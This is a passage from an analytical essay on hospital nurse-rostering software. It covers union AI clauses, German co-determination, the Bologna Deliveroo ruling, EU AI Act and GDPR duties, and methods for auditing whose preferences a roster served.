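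In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a new contract, less than two weeks after 99% of those voting had authorised a strike. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and runs until October 13, 2029 (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). It raises staffing levels and includes the hospital's first agreement on artificial intelligence, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. *A first* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, November 2, 2026) linked the agreement to growing concern among healthcare workers about AI in medical decisions.

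The term that bears most directly on a roster is the hospital's commitment to end forced rotating shifts, which make nurses switch from days to nights within one working week. A scheduler can apply this as a hard constraint but, like a weekly limit on hours, it applies only within each week, so it doesn't cover a switch between the last day of one week and the first day of the next. Because the commitment covers only forced rotation, the hospital also needs a record of who has agreed to rotate.

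If a staffing ratio is binding, a manager can't use the scheduler's forecast to justify going below it. But the AI agreement may not help Ruth with her Sunday request, which can be refused even when the roster meets every ratio.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, negotiated a broader agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers. Their *AI and Technology* (2025) sets up a taskforce of five union and five management members, who share information and make recommendations but have no veto. It requires the employer to inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but doesn't mention scheduling. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the agreement more generously, as the first comprehensive one of its kind by a major American healthcare employer, with worker input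 at every stage of decisions about AI.

Whether staff can enforce a promise depends on which document contains it. Disputes about the monitoring notice can go only through local contracts, not the national agreement. After strikes and a deadlock in national bargaining, Kaiser moved the open topics to local negotiations in January 2026. One of the unions, the Oregon Federation of Nurses and Health Professionals, told members in its guide to the deal (OFNHP, 2026) that many key terms would now be in their local contract, where they could file grievances over violations. Partnership programmes went into a separate addendum. A rest clause that a nurse can enforce is more useful to her in contesting a bad roster than a seat on a taskforce.

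A union veto over AI would be a stronger protection. The 2024 contract at HCA's Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars the use of AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian won their first AI safeguards in February 2026, after New York City's largest nursing strike in decades.

Contract clauses about AI can lead to disputes over whether a scheduler counts as AI. A hospital could describe its rostering program as ordinary optimisation, with some justification. A union would do better to name "any software that assigns or recommends shifts". Penn State's Labor School runs a learning collaborative for healthcare unions that collects contract language, so unions can draw on each other's wording.

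Some employers consult workers about AI without a contract clause requiring it, but they can then ignore the advice. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic are shaping AI investments and the design of tools. Nurses have been protesting against HCA's Timpani in the same year, so consulting some workers evidently doesn't resolve the objections of others.

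### German works councils

German law gives employees more say before a roster takes effect. A works council is a body that a company's employees elect, separate from any union. Under the Works Constitution Act, it has a right of co-determination over when daily work starts and ends and how working hours are spread over the week. The labour courts apply this right to shift rosters, including who works which shift. The employer therefore needs the council's agreement, either to each roster or to general rules for making rosters. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

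The council has a similar right over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have read this to cover any software capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A scheduler that records who swaps, who calls in sick and who takes extra shifts would almost certainly be covered. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

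Together these rights let a council challenge Ruth's shift, the rule behind it and the introduction of the scheduler. It could, for example, refuse the scheduler until the hospital agreed to limit night shifts and delete the record of sick calls.

But the council represents all the employees, and a majority may like a rule that hurts Ruth. It also generally can't decide how many nurses the hospital employs, which limits what any roster can offer. Public hospitals instead have staff councils under other laws, and Germany's many church-run hospitals have their own system of representation.

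### The Bologna ruling on Deliveroo

The best-known European ruling on a shift-booking algorithm concerns food delivery. Until November 2, 2020, Deliveroo riders in Italy booked their sessions for the coming week. Fava (2021), in *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*, explains that riders could start booking at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00, depending on their scores for reliability and for participation at peak times. Riders with high scores chose first, and those who got in at 17:00 had to take what was left.

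Three unions sued over a system in which riders could lose reliability points if they didn't cancel a booked session at least 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, the Bologna labour court ruled on December 31, 2020 that the system was discriminatory because it treated absences for legally protected reasons, such as sickness or a strike, like any other absence.

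Deliveroo applied the same rule to every rider, but the court looked at the rule's effects. A rider who joined a strike on Friday could lose her place in the queue for the following week. The court also rejected the idea that the algorithm could not detect why riders missed work. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some accidents and for failures of its own app, so it had chosen to ignore other reasons.

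The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000 in damages, according to IOE's *Italy*. The ruling probably affected riders' shifts less than this suggests. *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* quotes a Deliveroo statement that the ruling concerned an optional booking model the company no longer used.

The reasoning would fit some hospital schedulers well. Suppose a ward lets nurses with the fewest late cancellations choose their summer leave first. A nurse with a chronic illness would repeatedly be among the last to choose, even though the program had no information about her health. Rewarding nurses for flexibility could have the same effect. The ruling is less useful to someone like Ruth, who lost a Sunday because a colleague wanted it too. It also comes from a lower court in one country, so courts elsewhere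 don't have to follow it.

### European rules on AI and personal data

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

A scheduler that used appraisals and fatigue scores, like the Taiwanese one, would very probably be high-risk in an EU hospital. A program that uses only contracts, qualifications and requests is harder to classify. Working hours are arguably a term of the working relationship, but the program may not legally count as "AI", because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some mathematical optimisation from the definition. A hospital might therefore avoid the Act's duties by using a simpler scheduler, even if its rosters were no fairer.

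If the system is high-risk, the hospital must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and assign competent people to oversee it. A nurse can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if she can show that the decision affects her significantly and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A year of badly spaced night shifts could meet this test, though losing one Sunday off might not. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for this category of system to December 2, 2027.

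Data protection law already applies, whether or not a scheduler counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the nurse has consented, she can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

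If a nurse objects that a roster was an automated decision, most hospitals would answer that a planner approves it. That is a good answer only if the planner really reviews the roster and can change it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A nurse could argue that a draft roster is also an automated decision if planners almost never change it.

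A 2025 ruling on another credit check makes the right to information more useful. The court held that handing over a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, and suggested that it may be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual answer Ruth wants. But her own data may not have decided her Sunday, and Anna's request is Anna's personal data. The hospital could tell Ruth that a competing request took priority without identifying who made it.

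### What American nurses can use

A nurse in the United States has no general federal right to an explanation of her roster. If she has a union contract, she can file a grievance when the roster breaks it, and many contracts let an outside arbitrator make the final decision. This process works when the clause sets a clear limit, such as no more than three consecutive nights, but works badly when the clause promises to consider requests fairly.

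Federal labour law also requires most private employers to bargain with a recognised union over working hours. If a hospital changes those hours without bargaining, the union can file an unfair labor practice charge. Nurses at UPMC Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh made similar allegations on December 1, 2026, while negotiating their first contract (Weiss, 2026, *Magee-Womens nurses file unfair labor practice charges against UPMC*). The procedure can be slow, and a contract that already gives management control of scheduling may defeat the charge. Nurses without a union also have some protection when they complain together, though a head nurse who counts as a supervisor usually isn't protected.

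Other laws protect particular reasons for needing time off. A changed schedule can be a reasonable accommodation for a disability. Family leave law lets eligible employees take unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent. *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) involved a postal worker who wouldn't work Sundays for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer refusing such a request must show that granting it would place a substantial burden on its business.

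Two nurses who want the same Sunday off can have very different legal positions. One who keeps the Sabbath may have a strong claim, while one whose sister is getting married probably has none unless the ward's own rules give her one. If the scheduler treats both requests as preferences of equal weight, the hospital could break the law by refusing the first nurse. The hospital should enter legally protected time off as a hard constraint and keep the reason out of the roster.

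### Who objects for the patients

Patients have almost no way to challenge a roster. A woman who waits an hour for pain relief on Sunday night doesn't know whether the ward had five nurses or six, or who decided that five were enough, and she has probably gone home by the time she could find out. If she was harmed, she can complain or sue, but she would have to show that the shortage caused her injury. Studies of understaffing report average effects, which can't establish what caused one patient's injury.

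In England, national guidance from 2014 asks hospitals to let patients and relatives report "red flags", such as a delay of more than 30 minutes in pain relief, to the nurse in charge. A report may bring help during that shift. But the nurse in charge didn't set the ward's budget or the scheduler's weights, and may already be covering for a missing nurse.

Regulators have more power because they can demand staffing records, compare wards and punish hospitals that break rules. But many rules are vague. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have "adequate numbers" of nurses, and people can disagree about whether five were adequate. A fixed ratio is easier to check, but without enforcement hospitals may still ignore it, as many in South Korea did.

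Nurses' safety reports are more direct evidence of the problem, because a nurse sees the patient waiting. But a nurse on a dangerously understaffed shift has the least time to fill in a form, and she may fear her manager's reaction. A ward with few reports may therefore be safe, or its nurses may be too busy or too frightened to write them. Nurses also want more colleagues for their own sake, which is a reason to check their reports against the staffing record but not to dismiss them.

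Besides reporting, unions can strike for staffing ratios. This can also help patients, who can't strike but mostly want the same thing as nurses on ratios. Before the Allegheny contract, Jeff Perry, a nurse who may work in any of ten units on a given day, told a rally that the hospital had to respect its staffing ratios so that nurses could serve their patients (Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses emphasize need for safe staffing levels*). A union is a less reliable proxy for patients when its members want something that may be worse for patients, such as very long shifts or a guaranteed day off on a ward with nobody to fill the gap.

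Patient representatives have no such conflict of interest, but they need information and a vote. A former patient on a hospital committee can't object to thin staffing at night if she sees only a monthly average. The Taiwanese hospital's fairness committee had no patient members.

In Europe, the AI Act could give patients a limited way to challenge a scheduler. Before using a high-risk system, public hospitals and private providers of public services must assess how it could affect fundamental rights and identify the groups it is likely to affect. A hospital that took this seriously would include patients in its assessment of a scheduler. Anyone who believes a hospital has broken the Act can also complain to the authority that enforces it. But the Act doesn't require the hospital to ask patients what they think, and a patient who doesn't know about the scheduler is unlikely to complain about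 it.

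## How an auditor can tell whose preferences a roster served

An auditor can look for a pattern over many rosters, since one nurse's bad month doesn't prove that a scheduler favours her colleagues. The auditor can compare what different groups got, work out the hospital's priorities from its choices, rerun the scheduler with one setting changed, and read the record of manual changes.

### Comparing what groups got

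To compare groups, the auditor needs the shifts people worked, the requests they made and a list of who belongs to which group. For night shifts, the disparate impact ratio used in Taiwan is:

ratio = (group's night shifts ÷ all night shifts) ÷ (nurses in group ÷ all nurses)

Suppose 20 nurses worked 80 night shifts last month, and the five novices among them worked 30. The novices made up 25% of the workforce but worked 37.5% of the nights, a ratio of 1.5. In one table, Shia and colleagues accept ratios from 0.80 to 1.20, but elsewhere they set the upper limit at 1.25, so a ratio of 1.22 could pass or fail depending on which limit the auditor uses.

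They call this the four-fifths rule, after an American rule of thumb for hiring. But that rule compares each group with the most successful group, while their ratio compares a group with the whole workforce. Because the workforce includes the group itself, gaps look smaller. In the example, the novices worked six nights each and their colleagues 3.3, so the novices worked 1.8 times as many nights as their colleagues but only 1.5 times the workforce average.

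The choice of groups can reverse the verdict. Another ward of 20 nurses also had 80 night shifts:

| | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 nurses, 10 nights | 5 nurses, 30 nights |
| Experienced nurses | 5 nurses, 10 nights | 5 nurses, 30 nights |

Novices are half of the nurses and worked half of the nights, so the ratio of their share of nights to their share of nurses is 1. Nurses without children are also half of the nurses, but they worked 60 of the 80 nights, a ratio of 1.5. A hospital that checked only for differences by experience would miss this imbalance.

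Part-time work causes a similar problem. If five of 20 nurses work half-time and take 20 of the 80 nights, their ratio is 1 by headcount. But they account for only a seventh of contracted hours, so their ratio by hours is 1.75.

Requests can mislead even when the auditor picks sensible groups. Here, each group made 100 requests for days off:

| | Weekday requests granted | Weekend requests granted | All requests granted |
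|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74% |
| Experienced nurses | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 60% |

Novices had a smaller share of their requests granted on both weekdays and weekends, but a larger share overall because they mostly asked for weekdays, which are easier to grant. A single figure like HCA's 98% could hide a similar pattern.

Some differences between groups have a good reason. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024) tells its planners to run the automatic roster so that staff with agreed flexible working arrangements get priority. Those staff should therefore get more of what they ask for. The auditor can check whether the hospital offers such agreements to everyone on the same terms.

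A nurse's own requests can also cause a bad outcome. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues estimate some of their thresholds by making a roster for one nurse at a time and ignoring the ward's staffing needs. If that roster has two isolated working days and the nurse's real roster has five, an auditor shouldn't blame the ward for two of them but should look for an explanation for the other three.

A single month is usually too short to judge whose preferences a roster served. If a ward has 12 Sunday shifts and a quarter of its nurses are novices, three shifts are the novices' proportional share, and just one more raises their ratio of actual to proportional shifts to 1.33. An auditor who sees only a short period may also mistake it for favouritism when a nurse gets priority at Easter because she lost out over Christmas.

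To check whether a roster served patients, the auditor can count short-staffed hours on each ward and shift. If a ward needs six nurses a night and has seven on 14 nights and five on the other 14, it averages six but is short-staffed half the time. After Taiwan's legislature wrote nurse-to-patient ratios into law, the nurses' union objected that averaging over a whole hospital and month lets hospitals disguise severe understaffing, according to Washinmura's *Civic Groups Claim Average Calculation of Three-Shift Nurse-Patient Ratio Fails* (2026).

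Bad records can exaggerate a shortage. *Nurse Rostering* (2023), by NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services, reports that 39.8% of duties at Swansea Bay University Health Board in Wales counted as unfilled in January 2023. But the figure includes cancelled shifts that nobody had removed from the roster.

### Working out the weights from choices

An auditor who can't see the weights can estimate them from what the hospital chose. For example, the three rosters used earlier to compare ways of combining aims were A = (0, 8, 2), B = (8, 2, 2) and C = (0, 2, 5), where the numbers are short-staffed hours, refused requests and cost in thousands of euros.

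If the hospital picks B over C, it accepts eight short-staffed hours to save €3,000, so it values avoiding each of those hours at less than €375 (€3,000 ÷ 8). If it also picks B over A, it accepts eight short-staffed hours to avoid six refused requests, so it treats a short-staffed hour as less serious than three-quarters of a refused request.

One choice gives only an upper limit. Further months can narrow the range or contradict it:

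| Month | What the hospital did | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| May | Accepted 8 short-staffed hours to save €3,000 | Less than €375 |
| June | Paid €1,000 to avoid 4 short-staffed hours | More than €250 |
| July | Accepted 2 short-staffed hours to save €400 | Less than €200 |

No single value fits all three months, so inverse optimisation finds the weights that come closest. For each month, it measures how much worse the chosen roster scores than the best one available, then picks the weights that make the total gap smallest. At €250 an hour, May has no gap, and neither does June, where the chosen roster ties for best. In July the hospital accepted hours worth €500 to save €400, a gap of €100. Any other value gives a larger total, so the estimate is €250. The auditor should still ask what happened in July, because that exception may be more informative than the estimate.

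A real month has too many possible rosters to list. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a guess at the weights and solves the scheduling problem to find a roster that would score better than the real one under those weights. The method adds that roster to its comparisons, adjusts the weights and repeats until it finds no better roster.

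The researchers tested the method on invented rosters for five workers and ten time periods. One worker wanted to avoid the later periods, and the simulated planner tried to respect this preference only when the workplace needed 25 or fewer assignments. The method roughly recovered that threshold. The same approach might show that a hospital grants requests only in quiet months. But the simulated planner was a formula, and the researchers assumed that the analyst knew the labour costs and every hard constraint.

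The estimated weights can be wrong if the auditor doesn't know every rule the scheduler had to follow. In another of their tests, a factory planner maximised returns but never made more than five products at any site. When the analyst's model left out such rules, the method gave all three possible aims a weight of 1. When the model included them, returns got a weight of 48.8 and the other two aims stayed at 1. An auditor who doesn't know that two nurses can't work together could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the scheduler ignored their requests.

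Rejected options matter as much as rules. If no agency nurse was available that night, the hospital could not have chosen C, and the €375 limit no longer holds. If head office had capped extra spending at €2,000, the choice of B is some evidence of head office's priorities but little evidence of the ward manager's. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018) shows that relatively few past decisions can be enough to learn from, but it assumes that the analyst has the same information as the decision-maker and that each decision was the best available.

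Tired planners working by hand don't always find the best roster. When they don't, Kitaoka (2026) points out in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, existing methods learn "compromise weights". The paper proposes looking for weights that produce decisions better than the original in every respect. This could help a hospital make better rosters, but it is less suitable for an audit, because weights that improve on the planner's choices may not be the ones she used.

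### Solving the same month again

If the auditor can run the scheduler, she can change one weight or rule, keep everything else fixed and see who gains and loses. With equal weights on the three aims, the scheduler picks C. If she triples the weight on cost, it picks A, which saves the hospital €3,000 and gives patients the same cover, but the ward refuses six more requests.

She then needs to see whose requests those are. If all six are Ruth's, the change is much worse for her than it looks from the total. The Taiwanese researchers reran their rosters with seven sets of weights but published only averages and group ratios, which don't show how each person fared.

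The test requires the requests, absences, staffing requirements, weights and rules as they stood when the planner made the roster. It also requires the same software version and time limit, because a scheduler that stops early may return a different roster.

When several rosters have the same score, the scheduler can produce a different one on a rerun even if nothing has changed. The auditor should therefore rerun the original month several times before changing anything. If Ruth loses her Sunday in four of ten unchanged runs, losing it once after a change in the fairness weight is weak evidence that the change caused it.

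Reruns also keep the nurses' requests fixed. If the hospital really doubled the weight on weekend requests, nurses might make more of them, and each nurse could benefit less.

This test can expose a harmful rule before the rule hurts anyone. The auditor could add a week of sick leave to an invented nurse's record and see whether her chance of getting Christmas off falls. The Bologna court judged Deliveroo's booking system in a similar way. The company complained, in a statement quoted by DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*, that no actual case of discrimination had emerged at the trial and that the ruling rested on a potential effect. A hospital could make the same complaint about a rerun, but the test is meant to show what the rule would do.

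An auditor who doesn't have the vendor's program could try to rebuild it from written rules. In *ASTOR*, language models that wrote programs from such rules usually succeeded, but they were given all the scheduling weights, and a hospital's written rules may leave out settings that only the vendor knows. Before relying on a rebuilt scheduler, the auditor should check that it reproduces the scores of some real rosters.

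### Reading the log of changes

An auditor can see the formula's priorities in the scheduler's draft, and what people wanted instead in the overrides. A useful log records who asked for each change, who approved it, and who gained and lost.

| Change | Asked by | Approved by | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth gets Saturday off and Clara works | Ruth | Ward manager | Ruth | Clara |
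| Anna moves from a day shift to a night shift | Ward manager | Ward manager | Patients that night | Anna and the day team |
| Sunday night needs five nurses instead of six | Head office | Head office | The budget and one nurse | Patients |

Over a year, the auditor can see whether the same people keep gaining from roster changes. But if Ruth gained from six of ten changes, she may have asked more often than anyone else. To tell this apart from favouritism, the auditor also needs to see the requests that managers refused.

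Some changes never reach the log. A planner can mark a friend as unavailable before running the scheduler, so the draft already gives the friend the day off. The log should therefore cover the inputs and settings as well as the finished roster. A planner can also make a change under somebody else's login, so the log may name the wrong person.

Approval records are useful but limited. The software at Swansea Bay records the dates of two approvals for each roster, normally by a ward manager and then by a matron, a more senior nurse. In a sample of 12 rosters, matrons had sent back at least two, which shows that somebody was checking. But the dates don't show how carefully matrons read the others or whether they looked at anyone's requests.

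### What existing audits have checked

A search found no outside audits that examined whose preferences a nurse scheduler served, but several audits come close enough to show what is missing.

The Swansea Bay audit was internal, although a service shared across the Welsh health system carried it out. The auditors found that staffing templates matched the planned number of nurses on five wards, and that contracted hours matched payroll records for six people. They also found that nine of the 12 rosters had missed the deadline for the second approval. Their verdict was "reasonable assurance", but they reported no test of whether nurses got the shifts they had asked for.

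The software rates each roster red, amber or green on budget, safety, effectiveness, fairness and annual leave. The budget rating was always green because nobody had entered a budget. An auditor should also check what a green fairness rating is based on. NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services could not speak to ward managers, because of strikes and workload, and did not review who had access to which parts of the system.

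Government auditors in Australia are more independent of the hospitals. In 2018 the Auditor-General of New South Wales examined the benefits, budget and delays of HealthRoster, the state's hospital rostering system. iTnews' *NSW Health avoids budget disaster on new rostering system* reports that costs had risen to $125.6 million.

The Audit Office of New South Wales later examined overtime among prison officers, firefighters and paramedics. Its report, *Managing unplanned leave and overtime* (2026), found that procedures for offering extra shifts were clear and fair, but some staff, especially those with specialist skills, still worked a great deal of overtime. An audit of only the procedures could have missed this overtime. The auditors asked about policies, data and workforce planning, but not about the weights in a scheduler.

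The closest outside examination of a program that allocates shifts again concerns food delivery. Italy's data protection authority investigated Foodinho, whose "excellency system" scored riders and used the scores to assign delivery slots, usually an hour long. In July 2021 the authority announced a fine of €2.6 million, partly because the company lacked suitable safeguards against discriminatory automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. The authority was investigating whether the company had broken the law and did not set out to measure how well the slots matched riders' wishes.

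### Independence, secrecy and privacy

An internal committee can get the data quickly and understands the wards, but its members may be judging their own decisions. This could happen on the Taiwanese hospital's committee, where managers had a majority. A hospital and union could instead choose an outside auditor together and agree in advance that she will publish her findings, whatever they are.

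Vendors' own checks can't replace an audit. LeanTaaS, which sells AI software to hospitals, explains in *Fairness and Bias in Healthcare AI* that a committee of its own senior technical and compliance staff oversees its products. The company promises a bias assessment for every AI system that uses patient data, but that would not cover a scheduler that used only staff data.

A vendor may have a fair reason to keep its code secret from competitors, but it could still let the auditor run tests she chooses on its computers. She should include unaltered data from some real months, to check that she is testing the same program the hospital uses. The hospital has the most power to demand this access before it signs the contract.

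Nurses' privacy is harder to protect. Replacing names with codes gives little protection on a ward of 20, where colleagues can recognise the nurse who was away for all of August. Breaking results down by disability or religion could expose one or two people, but leaving those groups out could hide discrimination. The auditor could study individual records in confidence, combine small groups across several wards and publish only the totals. Shia and colleagues left agency nurses out of their study, so their ratios and satisfaction scores cannot show how the hospital treated those nurses.

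### The minimum record

A hospital that wants an auditor to be able to run all four tests needs to keep:

- every request, with its date, type and outcome, including requests the nurse withdrew
- each nurse's contracted hours, qualifications, experience, leave and flexible working agreement, with more sensitive group data stored separately
- the number of nurses required on each shift, who set it, how many came, and how many patients they had and how ill those patients were
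- the weights, hard constraints, software version and solver settings for each roster
- the scheduler's draft, the published roster and the shifts people actually worked
- every change to the inputs, settings or roster, with who asked, who decided and a short reason, including changes that managers refused
- the alternatives the planner saw, and the agency shifts she could have bought and their prices.

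Three versions of a roster for 30 nurses come to 2,520 cells a month, so they are easy to store. The hospital should keep the rosters for several years, because an auditor needs records from more than one Christmas to see whether the same nurses always work it. It can delete the personal details behind requests much sooner, because a general reason such as "medical appointment" is enough for these tests.
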